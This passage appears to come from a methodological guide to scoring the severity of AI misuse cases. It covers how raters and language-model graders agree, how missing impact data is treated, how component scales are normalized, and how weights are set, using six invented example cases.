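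Potential impact needs a limit, because almost any intrusion could lead to a catastrophe. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) met this problem in *Narratives Mislead* when they had language models score reports of software flaws. One report described a website that let users change their e-mail address without entering a password. A frontier model gave the flaw 6.1 out of 10, reasoning that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. When the researchers restructured the report to separate claimed consequences from observed effects, the model gave the flaw 4.2. Too strict a limit caused the opposite error. A weaker model gave a low score to a flaw that let attackers overwrite files, because the demonstration had only created a file.

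Feng and colleagues conclude that raters should score the capability the attacker holds once the flaw has been triggered. For misuse, a workable version is to score the harm an actor could do with the access and tools they already have. If the actor has working ransomware and a stolen password for one company's network, raters would count shutting down that company but not attacking its customers, unless the actor also has a way into the customers' systems.

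### Separate "no harm" from "harm unknown"

The table has a U as well as a 0 so that raters never have to enter 0 for something they don't know. Mengesha and colleagues say that one of the main problems with raw incident counts is that they treat missing data as absence of harm. When they had a language model classify incident reports, they told it to answer "indeterminate" rather than "false" when in doubt. They also had it give a lower and an upper bound for the amount of harm.

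Suppose investigators know the actor threat (5) and the model contribution (6) in case 4 but can't establish the impact. The known ratings give 17.5 + 21 = 38.5 points, and impact can add from 0 to 30 more.

| Treatment of the missing rating | Impact used | Severity score of case 4 | Rank among the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 38.5 | 5th |
| Middle value | 5 | 53.5 | 4th |
| Interval | 0 to 10 | 38.5 to 68.5 | 2nd to 5th |

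Entering a zero for missing data lowers the score of any actor whose victims are hard to find, so the score partly measures how much anyone has investigated. Entering the middle value is less extreme, but it presents a guess as a finding, and here it places case 4 half a point below case 3 though nothing about either case justifies the gap. The OECD handbook treats filling in missing data as a separate step before rescaling and weighting, which at least forces the builder to state the rule.

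The interval is the only treatment that doesn't invent information, but intervals can't be sorted directly. A team choosing which accounts to investigate can sort by the upper end, since an account that might be severe is worth checking. A published ranking should show both ends, or leave the case out and say so. Partial evidence often narrows the interval. For example, if investigators know that one company could not work for a day, impact is at least 5, and the score lies between 53.5 and 68.5.

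Some raters of software flaws fill gaps with the worst case instead. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports that analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which publishes CVSS scores, said they may do this when a description lacks key information. The rule is cautious for deciding what to patch, but in a misuse score it would put case 4 in second place with 68.5 points, and the worst-documented accounts would tend to rise to the top.

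### Measure agreement in a way that chance can't inflate

Two raters can often agree by chance when most cases deserve the same rating. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts and a language model judged whether 100 counselling dialogues were harmful. The model agreed with the experts on 78 to 87 percent of them, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.33 to 0.39.

Two raters who each call 85 percent of dialogues harmful at random will agree on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5 percent of them. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Actual agreement of 83 percent is only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.33.

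For ratings with an order, a weighted kappa treats a near miss as less serious than a wide one. The usual version squares the differences:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the raters' ratings of the same case) ÷ (average squared difference if their ratings were paired at random)

Suppose the first rater gave the impact ratings already used for the six cases, and a second rater worked independently.

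| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 9 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Second rater | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The squared differences average 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5. Pairing each of the first rater's six numbers with each of the second rater's gives 36 pairs, with an average squared difference of 12.6. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1.5 ÷ 12.6 = 0.88, which counts as "almost perfect" agreement under a common convention. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between cases rather than disagreement between raters, usually gives a similar figure.

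But with the second rater's impact ratings, case 3 scores 60 and moves from fourth place to second. Kappa is high because the six cases differ so much that a two-point disagreement is small by comparison. The builder needs kappa to know whether raters can tell severe cases from mild ones, and the size of the disagreement in rating points to know whether they can separate two cases with similar scores.

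### How well raters agree in practice

The closest published test to rating misuse impact showed poor agreement between raters. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports of ten AI incidents and rated each for ten types of harm. Their weighted kappa over the 100 ratings was 0.31. Ten incidents are few, and kappa tends to be low when most ratings fall on one level, as they may when an incident involves only one or two of the ten harms. Still, quantifiable criteria alone evidently don't produce agreement.

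Raters also disagree with themselves. Nine months after their main survey, Wunder and colleagues asked 59 of the participants to rate two of the same vulnerabilities again, mixed with two unfamiliar ones. The severity level changed for 68 percent of these participants. Zhang and colleagues looked for groups of vulnerabilities in which one organisation had used identical descriptions for the same type of weakness in the same product. Microsoft had given different CVSS ratings within 75 of 159 such groups. Some of these differences may be correct, since two flaws can differ in ways their short descriptions omit. Experts told Zhang and colleagues that organisations can also have legitimate reasons to rate the same flaw differently when their products have different protections. A rubric for misuse should therefore specify what raters may assume about the victim's defences.

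*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) contains a more encouraging result. Eight raters applied an early version of AIVSS, the scoring system for weaknesses in AI agents, to threats against a payment protocol. After two practice examples, all eight rated the same five threats, and each then rated one of two batches of ten. They entered only the component values, and the researchers calculated the scores and severity bands. Two raters' scores for the same threat fell in the same band 92 percent of the time.

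Chance-corrected agreement on those ratings was 0.984 by Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive than kappa to lopsided ratings, but 0.802 by Krippendorff's alpha, with a 95 percent interval from 0.52 to 0.98. Reporting only AC2 makes the agreement look much more certain than reporting only alpha, so both belong in the record, along with the plain percentage. These figures measure agreement on bands, and raters who differ on components can still end up in the same band.

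### Language models as raters

A developer with thousands of banned accounts will want a model to do most of the rating, as Anthropic already does for technical sophistication. Models' ratings can match people's when the rubric is detailed. In *SecRespond* (2026), a security expert and three language models graded how well AI agents had responded to break-ins, checkpoint by checkpoint. On 60 checkpoints, their agreement measured by weighted kappa was 0.94.

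Grading severity is harder. In *DART* (2026), a model grading the severity of harmful outputs matched human annotators exactly 69 percent of the time and came within one level 92 percent of the time (weighted kappa 0.59). In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two models and three people graded 80 samples on a five-level severity rubric. Models and people gave the same level about 85 percent of the time, at least as often as people agreed with one another. Both tests used AI-generated text, which is easier to read in full than the record of a criminal operation.

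Average agreement can hide errors that all point one way. Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 240 reports of software flaws whose CVSS ratings the vendor and the reporter had agreed on. The best prompt rated 49.6 percent of reports correctly, compared with 39.2 percent for answering "medium" every time. Every combination of model and prompt rated at least 45 percent of reports too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. The models read "could lead to" as evidence that something had happened, and they assumed the worst case where information was missing. The eight models are now old, but the inflated e-mail score came from Claude Opus 5.5, which was released much later. A misuse score with the same bias would include too few mild cases and too many severe ones.

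Adding more models doesn't necessarily fix this. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had several models rate over 31,000 vulnerabilities. The models got many of the same ones wrong, so combining them helped only marginally. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence that a rating is correct than agreement between independent raters would be.

The choice of grading model can also change a conclusion. Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026), in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, compared two customer-support assistants on 70 short conversations. The difference between the assistants was not statistically significant with GPT-4 as the grader (p = 0.65), but it was with a Llama model using the same rubric and weights (p = 0.0005). Even a single model may give different answers when it grades the same item again.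 When the MIT AI Risk Repository ran each of its graders three times on the same incidents, the most consistent gave the same answer 94 percent of the time on average and the least consistent 69 percent.

### A protocol for raters and graders

1. Draw a random sample of cases and have two people rate every component without seeing each other's ratings, the model's ratings or the total score. Ten cases are too few, since one changed rating moves exact agreement by ten percentage points. Even the 25 threats in *Beyond the Mandate* left a wide interval around alpha, so 50 to 100 cases is a sensible target.

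2. Save the independent ratings, and only then let the raters discuss their differences and agree on a final rating for each case. Agreement after discussion says nothing about the rubric. The reasons for the differences do, and each one should lead to a clearer anchor or a new ruling.

3. Set aside some of the agreed cases as a fixed reference set. It should cover every level of every component, with plenty of mild cases, because those are where the models in Feng's test failed, and a few with unknown impact. Nobody should use these cases to adjust the rubric or the model's prompt. The MIT team refined a prompt on the same ten incidents that it used for testing, and plans to hold back a separate set for that reason.

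4. Freeze the grader by recording the exact model version, prompt and settings, and run it several times on the reference set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) used 48 fixed items and three runs per grader to compare one model with its replacement. Since the items and their human ratings stay the same, any lasting shift in the scores must come from the grader, as *Who Drifted* (2026) explains. That matters most when a score covers several periods.

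5. Record an error range for each component, in rating points, and any tendency to rate too high or too low. In the small example above, the two raters differed by up to two points on impact, and the second rated half a point higher on average.

Suppose a full sample for the running example gave error ranges of ±1 point for actor threat and model contribution and ±2 points for impact. At the baseline weights, those errors would change severity by up to 3.5, 3.5 and 6 points. Each is larger than the 2.5-point gap between cases 3 and 4, so a later test of the ranking has to vary the ratings as well as the weights.

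## Put the components on a common scale

The six invented cases have ratings from 0 to 10 on every component, so the formula can use them directly. Many builders start with components on different scales, such as a 1-to-5 grade for the actor, a percentage for the share of the work the model did, and a loss in dollars. These need normalization, which means converting them to a common scale before adding them. The choice of normalization method can reorder cases even when the facts, ratings and weights stay the same.

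### Five methods and one set of cases

In these formulas, *x* is a case's raw value on one component.

- **Min-max on the observed range:** (*x* − lowest value in the set) ÷ (highest − lowest). The top case on the component gets 1 and the bottom case gets 0.
- **Min-max on fixed end points:** the same formula, but the builder chooses the lowest and highest values in advance and keeps them whatever cases arrive.
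- **z-score:** (*x* − mean) ÷ standard deviation, or how many standard deviations the case lies above the average.
- **Rank:** (position counted from the bottom − 1) ÷ (number of cases − 1). Percentiles work in much the same way.
- **Logarithm:** log *x* replaces *x*, usually before one of the other methods.

Min-max scaling is the most common choice for composite indices, according to *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011). At the baseline weights, the first four methods all rank case 1 first and cases 5 and 6 last among the six cases, but they differ in how they order the three in between. All scores below are on a 0-to-100 scale except the z-scores.

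| Method | Case 2 | Case 4 | Case 3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end points, 0 and 10 | 59.5 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Observed range | 52.5 | 51.25 | 51.25 | 2, then a tie |
| z-scores | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.085 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Ranks | 52 | 53 | 54 | 3, 4, 2 |

Cases 3 and 4 tie because of the ranges that the six cases span, which are 2 to 9 on actor threat, 3 to 9 on model contribution and 1 to 9 on impact. Dividing each component's weight by its range makes one rating point worth 35 ÷ 7 = 5 points of severity on actor threat, 35 ÷ 6 = 5.83 on model contribution and 30 ÷ 8 = 3.75 on impact. Case 4 is rated two points higher than case 3 on both actor threat and impact, which adds 2 × 5 + 2 × 3.75 = 17.5, and three points lower on model contribution, which subtracts 3 × 5.83 = 17.5. These values come from which cases happened to be in the set rather than from a deliberate choice,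 which is a reason to check each component's real influence when choosing weights.

### When an unrelated case changes the order

Adding a case can change the order of cases 3 and 4 even though it provides no information about either. If the team adds a seventh case with ratings of 5, 5 and 10, the range of impact grows to nine points, each point of impact adds only 3.33 to the score, and case 3 leads case 4 by 50.0 to 49.2. If the seventh case has ratings of 5, 10 and 5 instead, each point of model contribution adds only 5, and case 4 leads by 48.75 to 46.25.

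Ranks have the same fault. For example, a new case with ratings of 4, 2 and 5 is milder than case 4 on every component. It falls between cases 3 and 4 on actor threat and on impact, so adding it moves case 4 one place further ahead of case 3 on both. Case 3 led by 54 to 53 before the addition, and case 4 leads by 60.8 to 50.8 after it.

Decision analysts call this rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) defines it as a change in the ranking after a modification that should not affect it, such as adding or removing an alternative. (AHP is the analytic hierarchy process, a method that derives scores from pairwise comparisons.) In a supplier selection study in *PEJWAK*, Edalatpanah (2026) found that rankings reversed after the set of options changed, and traced the reversals to the normalization step.

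*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* reports Saaty and Vargas's argument that reversals can be legitimate, because a new alternative can change the context of a decision. This has some force for misuse cases, since the first operation that an AI agent ran largely by itself probably did change what investigators regarded as a high model contribution. But such changes belong in the anchors, where people can see them and argue about them. A formula that revises the exchange rates whenever an extreme case arrives makes the change without making it visible, even when investigators have learned nothing from the case.

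Fixed end points prevent the problem because a case's score then depends only on its own ratings and on constants. Cases 3 and 4 stay at 54.0 and 56.5 whatever else is in the set. However, someone has to choose the constants, and the choice matters. For a rating scale, the obvious choice is the ends of the scale. A quantity such as money has no natural maximum, and a case may one day exceed the chosen one. The builder can then cap the component at 1, which gives all losses above the maximum the same score, or let it score above 1.

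### Very large losses

Harm counts are usually skewed, with many small cases and a few very large ones. The table uses invented losses that fit the six cases' impact ratings. Its logarithmic column uses fixed end points of $1,000 and $100 million.

| Case | Loss | Observed range | z-score | Rank | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | 100 | 2.21 | 100 | 86 |
| 2 | $3 million | 15 | −0.13 | 80 | 70 |
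| 4 | $400,000 | 2 | −0.48 | 60 | 52 |
| 3 | $50,000 | 0.2 | −0.53 | 40 | 34 |
| 5 | $5,000 | under 0.1 | −0.54 | 20 | 14 |
| 6 | $2,000 | 0 | −0.54 | 0 | 6 |

Scaling on the observed range lets one outlier compress all the scores below it. The loss in case 4 was 200 times the loss in case 6, yet case 4 gets only 2 points. Fixed end points on the raw dollars would do no better, because they keep the scale constant but leave the data skewed. The z-scores also put cases 3, 4, 5 and 6 within 0.06 of one another, and Paruolo and colleagues warn that standardization may not work well on very skewed data. One remedy is to trim extreme values. The Environmental Sustainability Index, an example in the OECD handbook, moves any value beyond the 2.5th or 97.5th percentile to that percentile.

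Ranks aren't affected by outliers because they ignore the distances between values, but this also exaggerates trivial differences. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries by average years of schooling. The Netherlands (9.4 years) and Japan (9.5) are three places apart, while Austria (8.4) and Hungary (9.1) are only one place apart. Percentile bands, which give one score to every case in the top 5 percent, a lower score to the next band, and so on, produce the same spread of scores even when the data hardly vary.

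Taking logarithms of losses keeps the cases apart and preserves some sense of the distance between them, because every tenfold increase in losses adds the same amount, here 20 points. The money column of the impact anchors in the previous section is already logarithmic, since each row starts at ten times the loss of the row below. A builder who uses those anchors doesn't need to take logarithms separately.

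A builder who puts losses on a log scale also accepts that going from $5,000 to $10,000 is as serious as going from $5 million to $10 million. This seems tolerable for deciding which case to open first, but it isn't for adding up harm. Ten cases of $100,000 each have a higher average logarithm than one case of $10 million and nine of $10,000, although the total loss in the second group is about ten times as large. Few people would accept that going from 10 deaths to 100 is no worse than going from 1 to 10.

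Zeros are a problem here, as they were in the geometric mean. A common fix is to add 1 to every value before taking the logarithm, but the result then depends on the unit. In dollars, going from no loss to $5,000 adds 3.7 to the logarithm, and going from $5,000 to $5 million adds 3.0. In thousands of dollars, the same two steps add 0.8 and 2.9. Adding 1 is safer for counts of people, which have a natural unit. For money, a stated floor such as $1,000 is easier to defend.

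### Comparing one period with another

Suppose three cases in one half-year have impacts of 2, 4 and 6, and three cases in the next have 5, 7 and 9. The average rises from 4 to 7. If the builder computes z-scores within each half-year, both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the scores no longer show the rise.

Computing z-scores within each period removes any trend in the average severity score, whatever the data or weights. Each component's z-scores average zero in every period, and the average severity score is a weighted sum of those averages, so it is also zero. Ranks within each period also have a constant average, apart from the treatment of ties. Scaling by each period's observed range doesn't always remove a trend, but it does here because both sets become 0, 0.5 and 1.

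The OECD handbook solves this for z-scores by taking the mean and standard deviation from a reference year, usually the first, and using them for every later year. With the first half-year as the reference, the second set averages 1.84 instead of zero. Min-max scaling can also use a reference year, though later values may then fall outside 0 to 1. Using the joint minimum and maximum of all periods keeps every value inside the range, but the handbook notes that a new period can move those limits, and the builder must then recompute all the old scores.

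Fixed end points need none of this, and Paruolo and colleagues say the advantage of fixed end points is that scores stay comparable across repeated waves of an index. They are the best default for a misuse score that will run for several years, with logarithms or logarithmic anchors for quantities such as losses. ARiES fixes the limits on the points for each component, so its scores avoid the z-score problem.

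### Levels that have only an order

Fixed end points don't determine how far apart the levels between them are. The impact anchors only put the levels in order, which makes the scale ordinal. They don't establish that the step from 5 to 7 is two-thirds as large as the step from 2 to 5, and any other numbers in the same order would fit the anchors equally well.

Which group of cases has the higher average impact can depend on the numbers assigned to the impact levels. Suppose one group of two cases has impacts of 5 and 5, and another has impacts of 2 and 7. The averages are 5.0 and 4.5, so the first group looks worse. Squaring each level and dividing by 10 keeps the levels in the same order and on a scale from 0 to 10, but it changes 5 to 2.5, 2 to 0.4 and 7 to 4.9. The averages are now 2.5 and 2.65, so the second group looks worse.

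Neither answer is a mistake. The new labels are based on the judgment that steps near the top of the scale are larger than steps near the bottom, which is clearly true for money lost.

### When no recoding can reverse the comparison

Some comparisons between groups hold however the severity levels are numbered, as long as the numbers keep the levels in order. An analyst can check this by computing, for each level, the share of each group's cases at that level or above. If group A's share is at least as large as group B's at every level, and larger at one or more, A has first-order stochastic dominance over B, and no numbering that keeps the levels in order can give A the lower average.

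The reason is visible once the average is written in terms of these shares. If *f*(*k*) is the new label for level *k*, then

average = *f*(0) + the sum, over levels *k* from 1 to 10, of [*f*(*k*) − *f*(*k* − 1)] × (share of cases at level *k* or above)

The gaps between labels are never negative, so a group with larger shares reaching each level can't have a smaller average. If the shares cross, some set of labels will always reverse the result by making the gap very large at a level where the other group is ahead. In the example, all of the first group and half of the second reach level 5, but none of the first and half of the second reach level 7. Squaring the labels widens the upper gaps, where the second group is ahead. When the groups have impacts of 5 and 7 against 2 and 5, the shares don't cross, so the first group stays ahead under every recoding.

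If one group dominates another on actor threat, model contribution and impact, its average overall severity score is at least as high under every recoding and every set of non-negative weights.

Much of the debate about recoding concerns surveys that ask people how happy they are. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2014) describes two groups in which 55 percent of people are "not too happy". In the first group, 25 percent are "pretty happy" and 20 percent are "very happy". In the second, 30 percent are "pretty happy" and 15 percent are "very happy". The first group dominates, so it has the higher average whenever happier answers receive higher numbers.

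But Bond and Lang don't think this settles the matter, because each answer covers a range of feelings. When they fit a normal distribution to each group's answers, the first group comes out slightly *less* happy on average (−0.18 against −0.14). Misuse ratings have the same problem. Two cases rated at the level for losses of $1 million to $10 million may have caused losses of $1.1 million and $9 million. With dominance, a comparison holds when the levels get new labels, but differences within a level can still reverse it. A builder who keeps the dollar figures can check for those differences.

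The published version of the paper, Bond and Lang (2019), reverses the standard results in all nine of the prominent areas of happiness research it examines, using transformations it calls plausible. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that most reversals require people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way, and that the evidence suggests they don't. In American data from 1973 to 2006, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell as income per head rose. With the usual labels of 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell slightly. It rises only if the gap between the bottom two labels is more than 2.11 times the gap between the top two, and no labelling makes that rise statistically significant.

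The newest evidence lies between the two positions. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing and found that plausible recodings could reverse about 25 percent of the results, and unrestricted recodings about 60 percent. Their experiments suggest that people's use of survey scales is only mildly non-linear.

That reassurance doesn't apply to anchored impact ratings. Kaiser and Lepinteur measure non-linearity by how uneven the gaps between labels are, from 0 for equal gaps to 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. Squaring an 11-level scale scores 0.19 on this measure. If each row of the impact table spans two levels and a tenfold range of losses, each level stands for about 3.2 times the loss of the level below, and converting the levels back to dollars scores about 0.68. The table's levels are very unevenly spaced in dollars by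 design, while people rating their own lives may space their answers almost evenly. An average impact rating and an average loss can therefore easily move in opposite directions, so a builder should check what share of each group falls at each level before reporting that one group is worse than another.

### What AI Harmonics tested

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the spacing problem by using only the order of severity levels. Their data were 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, each recording a category of harm and an affected group. They ranked nine groups by the severity of harm to them, from artists (1) to the general public (9), and scored each of nine harm categories by how much its harms fall on higher-ranked groups. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harms lowest, at 0.51.

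As Vei and colleagues stress, their score doesn't depend on the numbers a user attaches to the ranks. But their formula works out to (average rank − 0.5) ÷ 9, which replaces those numbers with equally spaced ranks, and equal spacing is itself a choice. A category whose harms all fall on the group at rank 5 would score 0.50, and one whose harms are split evenly between ranks 2 and 7 would score 0.44. Squaring the ranks would reverse the order of the two categories, as it did with the impacts above.

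Vei and colleagues tested the ranking of harm categories by swapping randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring severity levels. They ran 20 scenarios each with one, two and five swaps and compared the resulting rankings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlations were between 0.97 and 1.00. With nine categories, exchanging two neighbouring categories gives 0.983 and two separate exchanges give 0.967, so the rankings changed very little.

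This is good evidence that small disagreements about the order of severity levels don't matter much when each score averages over many incidents. It doesn't show whether the spacing between levels matters, because every scenario kept the ranks equally spaced. It also doesn't cover large disagreements, because five swaps of neighbouring levels is a small change when reversing the whole order would take 36. When Vei and colleagues allowed any order, the score for political and economic harms could lie anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86, and the score for financial and business harms from 0.35 to 0.67, so either category could score higher.

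The test also ranked categories of harm rather than single cases, whose scores are more sensitive to a change because they aren't averaged. Swapping impact levels 4 and 5 would put case 3 ahead of case 4, as a second rater's extra point of impact did in the previous section.

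## Choose weights and check what they do

Once the components are on fixed scales, a builder still has to set the exchange rates between them. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) lists 12 mistakes that people often make in setting such rates. Some of the most popular weighting methods don't involve asking anyone for an exchange rate.

### Why "how important is it?" is the wrong question

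Builders can ask experts how important each component is, but the right weight also depends on how far each scale runs. The logarithmic loss scale in the previous section went from $1,000 to $100 million, which is five tenfold steps. At a weight of 0.30, each step adds 6 points of severity. If the builder ends the scale at $10 million, each of the four remaining steps adds 7.5 points. An expert who says only that losses deserve 30 percent of the total hasn't told the builder whether a tenfold increase in losses should add 6 points or 7.5. To keep that increase worth the same relative to the other two components on the shorter scale, the builder would have to cut the weight on losses to about 0.26.

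People rarely make this adjustment unprompted. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes an experiment in which people weighed salary against holidays when judging jobs. Salaries ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and holidays ranged from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25. Doubling the range of holidays should have doubled their weight relative to salary, but when people simply assigned importance, the weight didn't rise. Baron quotes Keeney calling this kind of error "the most common critical mistake".

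*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking people for weights. With direct importance ratings, the weights didn't change with the attribute's range. With swing weights and trade-off questions they did, though less than they should have. Trade-off questions also gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods did.

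### One swing-weighting exchange

In swing weighting, an expert judges how much it matters to move a component from one stated level to another. In the classic version, outlined in *Method Chunks Selection by Multicriteria Techniques* (2009), the expert imagines every component at its worst, chooses the one to improve first and gives it 100 points. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) argues that such extreme combinations can be unnatural. That applies here, because a case rated 0 on everything fails the gate on model contribution and isn't AI misuse. The exchange below therefore starts from a mild but possible case and raises each component from 2 to 8. The investigator and her answers are invented.

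1. The analyst describes a case rated 2 on every component, with a clumsy actor, slight help from the model and a loss under $10,000. Which component, raised to 8, would most increase the case's claim on her time? She chooses impact, which would mean that several organisations couldn't work for a day. That swing gets 100 points.

2. She chooses actor threat next. Turning the clumsy actor into a skilled and determined group adds about four-fifths as much concern, she says, so that swing gets 80.

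3. Having the model carry out most of the attack seems to her worth 40.

4. The analyst checks these answers by turning them into a choice. If the swings are worth 80 and 40, three points of actor threat equal six points of model contribution. A case with actor threat 8 and model contribution 2 should then tie with a case rated 5 and 8, if the impact is the same. But she would open the case rated 5 and 8 first. The analyst lowers its model contribution until she can't choose, which happens at 6. Three points of actor threat are therefore worth four of model contribution, and the 40 becomes 60.

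5. A last check compares impact with model contribution. At 100 to 60, three points of impact should equal five points of model contribution, and she agrees.

6. The three values add up to 240. Dividing by that total gives weights of 0.33 for actor threat, 0.25 for model contribution and 0.42 for impact.

The last step works because every swing covers six rating points. If the swings had different lengths, the analyst would first divide each swing's value by the number of points it covers. The builder also has to rescale any component with unequal steps before asking for these values.

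Baron reports evidence that correcting the investigator's first answer is mostly harmless, though it may seem to push them towards a particular answer. When researchers showed people the inconsistencies in their judgements about health and asked them to resolve the conflicts, nobody objected seriously, and different ways of measuring the same preference agreed better afterwards.

The UK government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* defines the swing as the gap between the best and worst options under consideration. That suits a single decision, but a misuse score used for years needs swings measured between fixed levels, for the same reason it needs fixed end points.

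### Other ways to get weights

The table shows what seven methods give for the running example. The weights are in the order actor threat, model contribution, impact.

| Method | Source of the weights | Weights | What the builder has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Nobody's judgement | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | One point is worth the same on every component |
| 100-point budget | Experts divide 100 points | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 if they choose the baseline | Experts keep the range of each scale in mind |
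| Pairwise comparison (AHP) | Experts compare components two at a time | 0.30, 0.16, 0.54 | A ratio of importance is an exchange rate |
| Swing weighting | Experts compare changes in level | 0.33, 0.25, 0.42 | Each step on a scale is worth the same |
| Principal components | Correlations among the ratings | 0.42, 0.13, 0.45 | Components that vary together deserve more weight |
| Benefit of the doubt | The most favourable weights for each case | Different for each case | Cases needn't share weights |
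| Regression | The best fit to a known outcome | Depend on the outcome | The outcome is what the score should measure |

Equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on how the builder divides severity into components. If a score has three equally weighted components and the builder splits one of them, impact, into financial and personal harm, impact's share of the total weight rises from a third to a half.

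In a budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the components and the builder averages the results. The OECD handbook recommends it as transparent and quick, but warns that experts may give points to whatever they think needs urgent action. The experts should also know the whole subject. In the handbook's example, biodiversity experts rather than ornithologists should weight a biodiversity index. A panel of only malware analysts would have the same problem weighting a misuse score.

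In AHP, experts say which of two components is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose an expert rates impact as twice as important as actor threat, actor threat as twice as important as model contribution, and impact as three times as important as model contribution, although strict consistency would require four times. AHP finds the weights that best fit all three answers, which are 0.54 for impact, 0.30 for actor threat and 0.16 for model contribution. The inconsistency ratio is about 0.01, far below the usual limit of 0.1. But the experts are still rating importance, and a low inconsistency ratio doesn't mean they had the components' ranges in mind.

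Principal components analysis finds the weighted combination of ratings that varies most across cases. In the six cases, actor threat and impact rise and fall together, so they get most of the weight. Model contribution, the only component specific to AI, gets only 0.13 because it varies independently. The OECD handbook explains that these weights correct for overlap between indicators and don't measure theoretical importance.

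The benefit-of-the-doubt method gives each case the weights that make its score as high as possible relative to the best-scoring case. Researchers use it for national indices partly because countries can't complain that the weights are unfair. But it scores misuse cases oddly. Case 3, the beginner with moderate results, has the highest rating for model contribution, so putting all the weight there gives it a perfect score, level with case 1. The method does show whether any set of weights could put a case at the top.

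Regression sets the weights by fitting them to data on something the score should predict, such as confirmed losses. In the running example, it would give almost all the weight to impact, because the impact ratings alone explain 99 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the invented losses. Raters base impact partly on losses, so the regression would mostly recover the rating rule. A better target would be investigators' rankings of whole case summaries, an approach close to conjoint analysis. Those rankings have distortions too. In an experiment that Baron cites, most people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but very few would do so to save $5 on a $125 jacket. An investigator who has just read about a $20 million theft may likewise undervalue a $50,000 one.

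The choice of weighting method can change a ranking. The OECD handbook weighted the same technology index for 23 countries in several ways. Switching from equal weighting to AHP raised the weight on university enrolment from 13 to 25 percent and moved Korea from fifth place to second.

Swing weighting is the best default for a misuse score because the people setting the weights judge the exchange rate between components directly. It also takes little time with three components. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) chose it over AHP and other methods because it needs few pairwise comparisons and non-experts can follow it.

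### From several experts to a weight set

Suppose three invented experts have gone through the exchange.

| Expert | Actor threat | Model contribution | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| The developer's head of model safety | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Threat-intelligence analyst | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The investigator's and the safety head's weights on model contribution average 0.35, the baseline value, at which case 4 leads case 3. But the investigator's weights widen that lead to 7.5 points, and the safety head's reverse the order. A builder who publishes only the average hides the two experts' disagreement about how to rank these cases.

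Averaging weights is reasonable when the differences between them are noise. In *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, the analysts took one expert through their procedure twice and reported the second round. A builder can also question each expert twice, average that expert's answers, and keep any differences between experts that remain after discussion. Those differences reflect what people value, so more careful questioning won't remove them.

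Instead of averaging, the builder can keep a weight set, which contains every weighting that reasonable people could defend. *Robust decision analysis* builds one from inequalities. An expert who can't give an exact ratio might say that the impact swing is worth between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the actor-threat swing. With swings of equal length, that means *w*ₐ ≤ *w*ᵢ ≤ 1.5 × *w*ₐ. A few such statements define a region of possible weights, and the whole region becomes the weight set.

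To combine several experts, the builder can keep every blend of their weights. This is safer than keeping only the weights that all of them accept, because there may be none. A looser set, defined by one lower and one upper limit for all the components, is easier to publish. In the running example, each weight can lie between 0.25 and 0.45, and the three must add up to 1. This set contains the weights of all three experts, the ARiES weights and equal weights. Its corners are the six ways of assigning 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 to the three components, and every other weighting in the set is a blend of them. The set leaves out the principal-components weights, because no expert argued for putting so little weight on model contribution.

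Testing only one alternative weighting can miss disagreements that a set of weightings might reveal. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) scores laws against misinformation by the powers they grant, with 1 point for ordering corrections, 2 for ordering removal, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. Each power is either present or absent, so each weight is the value of a complete swing from absent to present, and readers can easily judge whether one prison power equals five correction powers. Abbas and colleagues recomputed the index with equal weights and found the same pattern across regions, but warned that other weights might change the scores of individual jurisdictions. In the running example, an equal-weights test would miss the disagreement over cases 3 and 4 because it keeps the weight on model contribution below 0.40.

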